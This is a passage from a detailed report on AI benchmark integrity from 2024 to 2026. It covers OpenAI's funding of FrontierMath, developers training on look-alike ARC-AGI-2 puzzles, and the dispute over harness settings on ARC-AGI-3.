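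The main argument for taking a developer's money is that hard tests are expensive. Few people can write or review a problem that takes a specialist days to solve. Epoch AI's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 a problem, or $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems, before paying for staff, reviewers or software. One outside estimate put the whole project at $400,000 to $2 million. It assumed about 1,000 problems, so it may be too high, but even $400,000 is a lot for a small research group to spend on one test.

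Philanthropists might have paid for the test instead. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, so such donors could afford a project of this size. But that money also had to cover the rest of Epoch AI's research. Epoch AI had approached other possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, and without OpenAI's money the test might have arrived later or been much smaller.

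A good test also helps a developer find out whether its models are improving, and a company that trains on the answers can no longer use the test that way. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated problems. OpenAI therefore has a reason to protect FrontierMath, but not a decisive one, because it also gains when investors and customers see a record score.

The public also benefited from OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI used the problems to test models from many companies and published the results, including those that embarrassed OpenAI. A hard test with a known conflict of interest is more useful to forecasters than a saturated test that has no such conflict.

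If OpenAI had agreed, Epoch AI could have taken the same money without secrecy or exclusive access, by naming OpenAI from the start and keeping all the solutions to itself. OpenAI might have paid less for a test it did not control, and nobody has published the price of those terms. But it accepted a Tier 4 in which it could not see the questions or answers for 20 of the 48 private problems.

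## ARC-AGI-2 and training on look-alike tasks, 2025 to 2026

Withholding questions from a developer, as Epoch AI did with part of Tier 4, protects a test less when the developer can easily write similar ones. Tier 4 problems take specialists days to write, but a short program can generate thousands of coloured grids. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles with 240 hidden tasks. The AI firm IntuitionLabs notes that no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5 percent in early 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's best model had scored 95.8 percent.

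### Harder puzzles and a tighter contest

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, the ten colours and the two attempts, but its designers made the rules harder to find. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) summarises four ways they did this. Several rules may act at once, one step may depend on the result of another, a rule may apply only in grids with a certain cue, and a symbol may have a meaning that only the puzzle explains. In a harder version of the earlier red and blue puzzle, for example, the red cell might slide towards the blue one only in grids with a grey border, while a small key in the corner shows which colour takes the role of red.

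CompressARC, a small network with 76,000 parameters, starts untrained on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's demonstrations. It solved 20 percent of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but 4 percent in ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation also tested the puzzles on members of the public. Between two and ten people attempted each one, and *ARC Prize 2025* reports that each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. This was a better check than for ARC-AGI-1, whose private tasks had been tested by only two people. However, a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify, so a typical person may score well below 100 percent.

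Developers received about 1,000 training tasks, most of them from ARC-AGI-1, and 120 public evaluation tasks. The hidden tasks are split into 120 semi-private and 120 private ones. During the ARC Prize 2025 contest, the leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks, and the private tasks decided the final ranking. The contest required entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

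Scores were lower on the private tasks than on the contest leaderboard. MindsAI fell from 15.4 percent to 12.6, the ARChitects from 16.9 to 16.5, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.9 to 6.5. Each set has only 120 tasks, so chance could explain any one of these drops. But since all three scores fell, the teams may have overfitted slightly to the leaderboard, or the private tasks may be a little harder.

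The contest also gave each entry only 12 hours to solve all 240 hidden tasks, on four NVIDIA L4 chips without internet access. That is 12 minutes of one chip's time per task, or about $0.20. Nguyen and Trinh, who worked under the same limits in 2026, calculated that a model with 27 billion parameters could write about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for only one long attempt. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used 138,000 tokens on a single puzzle from the easier ARC-AGI-1. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had solved the same puzzle with 96 tokens.

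Companies that tested their models on the semi-private tasks could spend far more. The table shows where the two races stood in December 2025. Its figures come from ARC Prize (2025), except those for Deep Think, which come from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

| System | Hidden set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
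| Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |

Nobody came near the 85 percent required for the contest's grand prize. The contest limited compute during the 12-hour run, so entrants couldn't raise their scores by spending heavily on test-time compute. But teams could spend as much as they liked on preparing their models beforehand.

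### How look-alike tasks get round a hidden set

A developer who wants to prepare a reasoning model for hidden puzzles can proceed as follows:

1. Write programs that each draw grids according to some rule, or have a language model write them. Every program produces demonstrations, a test input and the right answer.
2. Let the model attempt the generated puzzles, writing out its reasoning each time.
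3. Compare its answers with the ones the programs produced, and discard the attempts that failed.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
5. Repeat with the improved model, which will solve some puzzles that the old one could not.

Suppose every hidden puzzle combines two of 60 basic ideas, such as "slide until touching" or "recolour the largest shape". There are 1,770 possible pairs, so a developer who generates 100,000 random puzzles covers each pair about 56 times. A search of the training data would not find the hidden grids, but the model has been trained on every kind of rule in the test. If each puzzle combines three ideas, the same number of puzzles covers each combination about three times. With four ideas there are 487,635 combinations, and the training puzzles cover fewer than one in five.

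ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more rules, which makes this kind of preparation harder. A developer can respond by generating more puzzles. Practising on them may also teach the model to combine ideas it has not seen together, which would be a real ability, though perhaps one limited to coloured grids.

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with look-alike tasks and published them. Language models wrote the puzzles and the code behind them. According to NVIDIA, the team broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new ones in stages, using stronger models as it went. NVARC produced 103,000 synthetic puzzles and a training set of 3.2 million altered versions. It trained a small model to go straight from grids to grids, without the written reasoning in the steps above. It then applied test-time training to each hidden puzzle.

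NVIDIA wrote that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". NVARC had done the work of inventing rules on its own computers before the contest run began. The team had also cut its main model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, mostly the ten colours and layout markers, so the model can no longer write a sentence, and its skill at ARC has no direct use for other tasks.

A later result from NVIDIA shows how much such preparation can raise a score. In October 2026 the company's general-purpose model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A year earlier, an entry built mainly on NVARC's 4-billion-parameter puzzle model had scored 24 percent. The comparison is rough, since NVARC also used test-time training and combined more than one model, but a forecaster who took the 24 percent as a sign of NVIDIA's progress in general AI would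 have been badly misled.

Training on more look-alike puzzles does not always help. The ARChitects, who came second, listed synthetic data among the things that had not helped them much. Nguyen and Trinh built a collection of 95,993 puzzles. They rejected 39 percent of their 89,600 candidate rules because, on a fixed set of test grids, each did the same thing as another rule or a rotated or mirrored version of it. They also rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve. When they trained NVARC's published model further on real ARC puzzles, its average score on the semi-private tasks rose from 29.0 to 31.7 percent. A version that also trained on their whole synthetic collection scored 28.6 percent.

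The model in that experiment had already trained on NVARC's own puzzles, so the result does not show that those puzzles were useless. The new puzzles were also poor imitations. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10 percent of their examples, compared with 70 percent in the public evaluation tasks. The key factor seems to be how closely the practice puzzles resemble the hidden ones, which a developer can judge from the public tasks.

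### Refinement loops

The winning contest entries did much of their work before the run, but companies could also spend heavily while their models were answering. Many of the gains of 2025 came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops. The system proposes a rule, tests it on the demonstrations, feeds the errors back to the model and asks for a better version, until the rule fits or the budget runs out. Greenblatt's repair step in 2024 was a single round of this. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a loop that evolved instructions in plain English instead of Python code and reached 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

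The start-up Poetiq built a harness that runs such a loop around other companies' models. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, a gain of roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Deep Think, Google's own way of giving Gemini 3 more time to reason, gained only about 7 points over Gemini 3 Pro for each tenfold increase.

Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task, so the harness did not depend on one model. However, *ARC Prize 2025* describes the harnesses it covers as specific to their domain, and like Greenblatt's method, they need answers that a computer can check.

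By late December 2025, Poetiq had scored 75 percent on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human performance, but a model may have seen the public tasks in training. In February 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9 percent on the semi-private tasks, at $38.99 a task, for the system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). The system produces candidate answers by several different routes and has a language model judge them. Data-retention rules for the semi-private tasks stopped it from running and revising its programs as it normally would, which Land says lowered its accuracy.

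ARC Prize expected companies to build such loops into their own models, and outside harnesses soon lost their lead. In the same month that ARC Prize verified Poetiq's score of 54 percent, OpenAI reported 52.9 percent for GPT-5.2 without an outside harness.

### What the colour code shows

Language models receive ARC puzzles as digits, which people see on a screen as colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize does not tell the models about these colours or name the test. Even so, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

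ARC Prize's conclusion that ARC data must be well represented in the underlying model is hard to dispute. A random choice of two of the ten colours would get both right about once in 90 tries, and the model can't have borrowed the colour code from standard computer terminal colours, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

But any developer who trains on a large part of the web will include some ARC material by default, because the puzzles have been online since 2019, along with papers, forum posts and code that list the colours. Look-alike puzzles written as digits would not teach a model the colour code, because they contain no colour names. The model must have read text that connects the digits with the colours, or reasoning that uses them. Deep Think's remark is therefore much better evidence that Google's training data included material about ARC than that Google generated puzzles to raise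 its score.

The remark is also weak evidence of how many puzzles Deep Think would have solved without that exposure. Knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. The model may also have learned much more useful things, such as which kinds of rules the designers like, or it may have learned almost nothing else. ARC Prize believed that the exposure was helping models but did not know by how much. It also wrote that "we cannot tell" whether developers had exposed the models "incidentally or intentionally".

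A better way to measure the effect is to change the format without changing the puzzle. Beger and colleagues did this by replacing the digits in ARC-AGI-1 with other symbols, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell. But this test detects only reliance on the digits, because a model that had learned the rules ARC uses most often would keep that advantage with any set of symbols.

ARC Prize's broader explanation was that the public and hidden tasks had become too similar, so a model could overfit to the format and still solve hidden puzzles it had never seen. This similarity came partly from the organisers' efforts to make the test fair. They calibrated the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that scores on them would be comparable, but the more closely the sets matched, the more useful the public tasks were as a guide for generating practice puzzles. If the hidden puzzles had been very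 different, developers could have learned less from the public ones, but the scores would have been hard to compare. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the static grid format with interactive games.

### Company scores reach the ceiling

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 35 points higher than GPT-5.1, which had scored 17.6 percent. Targeting the benchmark could produce a jump like that, but so could an ordinary improvement in ability, because the S-shaped curve that links ability to scores is steepest in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 percent in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November. On the same curve, the 35-point jump represents only about 1.6 times as much added ability as the 6.6 points between these two models.

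Small differences near the top are mostly noise, however. With 120 tasks, a score of about 94 percent has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. Seven models released in October and November 2026 show how the test had stopped separating the leaders while it still separated the others:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% |
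| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 88.5% | 61.8% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 74.0% | 23.5% |

The figures come from ARC Prize. Ten entries in its list have exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that the leading models all fail on the same one or two puzzles. The lower half of the table shows that some capable models still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. The lower-scoring models may have less general ability, or their developers may have prepared less for this test. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

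### The contest of 2026

In March 2026 ARC Prize announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the contest would be the last official one on the test and that the top score would win the Grand Prize. By June it had changed the rules so that the Grand Prize of $275,000 would go to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, with a separate $150,000 bonus for scoring at least 85 percent on the private tasks. Under both sets of rules, an entrant could win the Grand Prize without the 85 percent score that earlier contests had required. A forecaster using the award of the prize to measure progress would have needed to notice that it no longer required that score.

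ARC Prize published the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams had passed 85 percent on the private tasks, and they shared the bonus. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, up from NVARC's 24.03 percent the year before. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

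Chen's score is stronger evidence than the company scores for two reasons. The private tasks had never been sent through company interfaces or used for scores on the live leaderboard, so leaked items are an unlikely explanation. The system also had to run offline within the contest's limits, so Chen could not have achieved the score by spending heavily on test-time compute. In December 2025 ARC Prize had judged that AI systems needed only more engineering to reach 85 percent accuracy, but that reaching it cheaply would require new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had reached 85 percent cheaply.

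It is harder to judge whether they needed new ideas. The winning solutions are open source, but Faisal mentions only symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, both in general terms, and does not explain Chen's method or its training data. It is therefore not yet clear how much better models, look-alike tasks and better use of the 12 hours each contributed to the 91.25 percent.

Nguyen and Trinh describe in more detail a system that ran in the same setting but scored much lower. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, and trained it on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. They also limited how long it could think, started a first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempts, and had the model write a program after each answer to check it on the demonstrations. Its score on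 the semi-private tasks rose from 26.8 to 44.0 percent, and most of the gain came from these three changes to how the model was run. ARC Prize had measured 42.4 percent for the original model without the time limit, so the changes mainly recovered performance lost to that limit.

A larger Qwen model, shrunk to fit the chips, reached 56.7 percent. NVARC's puzzle model, with further training and a better schedule, averaged 33.1 percent. On this evidence, better general-purpose open models raised contest scores far more than extra puzzle training did. However, Alibaba's training data for Qwen may include look-alike tasks, in which case the models that entrants downloaded had already been trained on them.

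Systems with hardly any general knowledge set a rough lower bound on what specialised work can achieve. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.3 percent of the public evaluation tasks and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the 2026 leaderboard. It is far too small to have the broad abilities of a commercial language model, yet it did better than Gemini 3 Pro had done on its own a year earlier.

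## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over test set-up, 2026

ARC Prize thought developers had been able to prepare for its first two tests because the hidden puzzles looked too much like the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, it set up a small game studio, replaced the puzzles with simple video games and designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. When it released the test on 25 March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on how much of its reasoning the test set-up let it keep from one move to the next.

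### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, though a game may offer only some of these actions. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

A game of this kind might show a grid with a small blue square, some grey walls and two striped patches. The player presses the first key and the square moves up. After a few more presses, the player knows how to steer but not where to go. Crossing one of the patches turns the square red, which lets it pass through a wall that stopped it before. The level ends when the square reaches the second patch, and the next level adds a wall that only a yellow square can pass. The earlier puzzles mainly tested whether a solver could work out a rule from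 examples. Here the player must also decide what to try, guess the goal and plan a route to it.

The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects. The first level of each is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To guard against lucky guessing, the designers wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed exceptions for tutorials. They also judged that two games probably overlapped too much if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

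ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. It considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

### Defences against preparation

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. ARC-AGI-2 had far more public tasks than hidden ones. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 also use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap with the public ones, so studying the public games should help less. ARC Prize reports that the contestant in third place at mid-year found scores on the public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

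*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In the first, a developer builds a system using knowledge of the public games and tests it on those games. To show how little such a score means, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize's official leaderboard never reports scores on the public set.

In the second kind, a developer prepares for this type of game in general, either by training a model on look-alike games or by writing a harness that contains useful strategies. The leaderboard excludes harnesses made for the test, which appear on a separate community leaderboard where entrants mostly report their own scores. Models trained on look-alike games are much harder to exclude. Under its ARC Prize policy, the foundation chiefly tests widely used models, and a commercial provider must earn more than $10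 million a month. The theory is that a company with so many customers has good reason to keep its models general, though it could still add a few thousand games to its training data without harming its product.

The rule against harnesses draws on an experiment ARC Prize ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with the Duke one. On the game BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the Duke harness.

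ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough, since it played TR87 almost perfectly with the right help. This seems sound. ARC Prize also concluded that a harness's success on games its makers have seen does not carry over to other games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* supports this by calling TR87 a known environment, but TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. If TR87 was new to them, the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

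This is still a good reason to keep harness scores separate, because a result that varies so much from game to game is weak evidence about the model. But it also suggests that the idea behind the Duke harness was useful beyond the games its makers had studied. In December, Alexis Fox, who had worked on that harness, and co-authors won first place in the contest's paper track for a similar method, according to Faisal.

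### How the score works

An agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. For each level that the agent finishes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline for that level and a is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. The final score is the average over all the games.

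Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent finishes three of them:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.62 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 1.62 / 15, or 10.8 percent. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the median person, and this agent only just finished level 3 within that limit.

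An agent that beats the human baseline on a level can earn slightly more than full marks for it. ARC Prize limits this bonus so that one lucky exploit can't inflate the result. It also caps the score for each game at the weighted share of levels finished, which is 6/15, or 40 percent, in the example.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks an agent that needs twice as many actions as people deserves much less than half the score. Without the square, the agent in the example would have scored 17.3 percent. The drawback is that very different agents can get almost the same score. An agent that finished all five levels but took 30 actions on each would score 11.1 percent, close to the score of the example agent, which got stuck on level 4. For many purposes, a slow agent that always succeeds is far more useful than one that gets stuck.

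Only moves in the game count as actions in the score, so an agent can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run separately.

The human baseline is open to criticism too. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the launch result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100 percent means that people can solve every game, but a game could qualify when only two of the ten people who tried it solved it. The 0.26 percent is an efficiency score, and OpenAI later estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score about 48 percent on the same scale.

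Two features of the baseline help explain this. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, or the higher of the middle two. People who failed the level don't affect its baseline, although a failure counts as zero in an agent's score. Squaring also lowers slow players' scores more than it raises fast players' scores. A tester who scored 48 percent therefore did about as well as other testers, and an AI system at 100 percent would be well above the average person.

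The scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because an agent must finish each level to reach the next and the later levels carry most of the weight. Suppose a game has seven levels, about the average for the public set, and an agent has the same chance of finishing each level it reaches. Suppose also that the agent matches the human baseline whenever it succeeds.

| Chance of finishing each level | Expected score |
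|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% |

Real levels get harder as the game goes on, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show that an agent can have a fair chance of passing each level and still get a very low score on the leaderboard, and that a forecaster should not read a rise from 7 to 60 percent as an eightfold gain in ability.

### The first scores

In March 2026 Opus 4.6 led the semi-private leaderboard with 0.50 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's score.

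A much simpler system had already done better on an early version of the test. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, a small neural network called StochasticGoose scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those first, relying on chance to find a winning combination. The scores are not directly comparable, since the full test has many more games and ARC Prize used the preview to revise the test's design. Still, the result suggests that the language models of early 2026 had trouble with something more basic than difficult reasoning.

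On 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI found its own score hard to believe, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, blamed two features of the official harness:

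1. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.
2. When the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

Each grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 grids would fill that space. People take about 50 moves to complete the sixth level of vc33, so by the end of a long level, a model could have lost its record of how the level began.

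OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

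Some of the coverage compared scores from different sets of games:

| Model and harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, official harness | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, although the first score came from games anyone can study and the second from hidden ones. If the new settings also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games, it would reach about 22 percent, still below Opus 5's score.

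It is hard to adjust for the difference between the sets because ARC Prize has made conflicting statements about it. In the April 2026 version of its paper, ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones. In a later policy, it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set.

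ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but allowed general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

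### Two set-ups and two kinds of fairness

ARC Prize adopted this approach for GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

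| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, as EconoTimes noted in October. The two best scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Extra reasoning made a large difference with the standard harness, where Astra had to reconstruct more of its earlier thinking, but very little with the adapter.

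The adapter runs also cost less, so more test-time compute does not explain OpenAI's higher score. The 99.9 percent run still cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they solved. Every run in the table also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's published policy.

The policy says only that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The argument for the adapter is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test, and a person who forgot every thought after each move and had only notes to rely on would be at a serious disadvantage. Customers also use OpenAI's products with these settings on. ARC Prize had already agreed, in its April paper, to treat whatever happens behind a company's interface as part of the model.

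The argument for the standard harness is that it treats companies alike, whereas with an adapter each company supplies part of the testing equipment. Chollet's condition was that nobody had developed the settings for ARC-AGI-3. It was easy to accept in July that OpenAI's settings met this condition, because the company already used them elsewhere. The condition will be harder to check in future, now that companies know how much memory management affects the score. However, the standard harness is biased towards models that happen to write good notes, because it deletes the recorded reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to rely on.

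The adapter score is better evidence on whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. The standard harness is more useful for following progress over time, because its rules seem close to those of March, when ARC Prize told each model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. With the standard harness and no adapter, the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in less than six months. The dispute over set-up therefore concerns the last 37 points of the rise, and something else must explain the first 62.

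ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Finding solutions by trial and error would have taken far more actions. The replays show that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves.

### NVIDIA's perfect score on the public games

Two weeks before Astra's results, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. AVO had finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

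NVIDIA describes AVO as a general-purpose coding agent for long tasks, with a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steps in when the agent gets stuck. NVIDIA first used it to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agent explored more than 500 approaches and produced 40 versions, the best up to 10.5 percent faster than an established program called FlashAttention-4. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA says it kept the underlying agent and changed "only the environment-specific tools and evaluation". It presents the result as proof that good system design can achieve what a model alone cannot.

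ARC Prize anticipated this situation in its rules. NVIDIA could study all 25 games while it wrote those tools, and a program that merely replays human moves gets the same score. The score therefore can't confirm that NVIDIA built a general agent, though the company's earlier work on kernels makes that claim plausible and nothing suggests that it copied solutions.

NVIDIA also says that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. The 30 percent appears to be the model's score on the hidden games, so the comparison mixes the effect of the harness with the difference between the two sets of games. Astra's 99.9 percent makes it more plausible that better memory can produce such a large gain, but Astra is a different model and was tested on games that OpenAI had not seen.

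### Whether developers trained on games

A hidden test and a plain harness do not protect against a company training its model on thousands of similar games. The evidence on whether any company has done this is indirect.

The most direct evidence is Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

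Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and that the conventional game may not have tested novelty, since its mechanics were familiar. Both points are fair. A model that has read a great deal about video games could guess common rules without special training. The lower score on the unusual game is harder to explain this way, but it comes from only one game.

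ARC Prize's list of results offers another clue. Some models with similar scores on the older puzzles did very differently on the games:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 78.1% | 5.8% |

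The list does not give the harness used for each score, and differences in harness could explain part of these gaps. They are unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, since the adapter added about half that to Astra's score at maximum effort. So a model that is good at the grid puzzles, whether through general ability or practice, is not necessarily good at the games. The leading companies may build better agents because they have trained them for long programming tasks, which also involve exploring, remembering and planning. Or they may have trained on games while the smaller developers did not.

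The design of the hidden games is some evidence against the second explanation. If they really have little in common with the public games, a developer would have gained little by imitating the public ones. But a developer could generate a far wider variety of games, and a model that learned to play thousands of them might play new ones well too. That ability would still be limited to games unless it also showed up in other work.

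### The position in December 2026

ARC Prize announced the year's results on 4 December. The standard-harness scores below come from Faisal, and the others come from ARC Prize's list. Faisal confirms that the 100 and 97.5 percent scores came from provider adapters. The 97.7 percent score presumably did too.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
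| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

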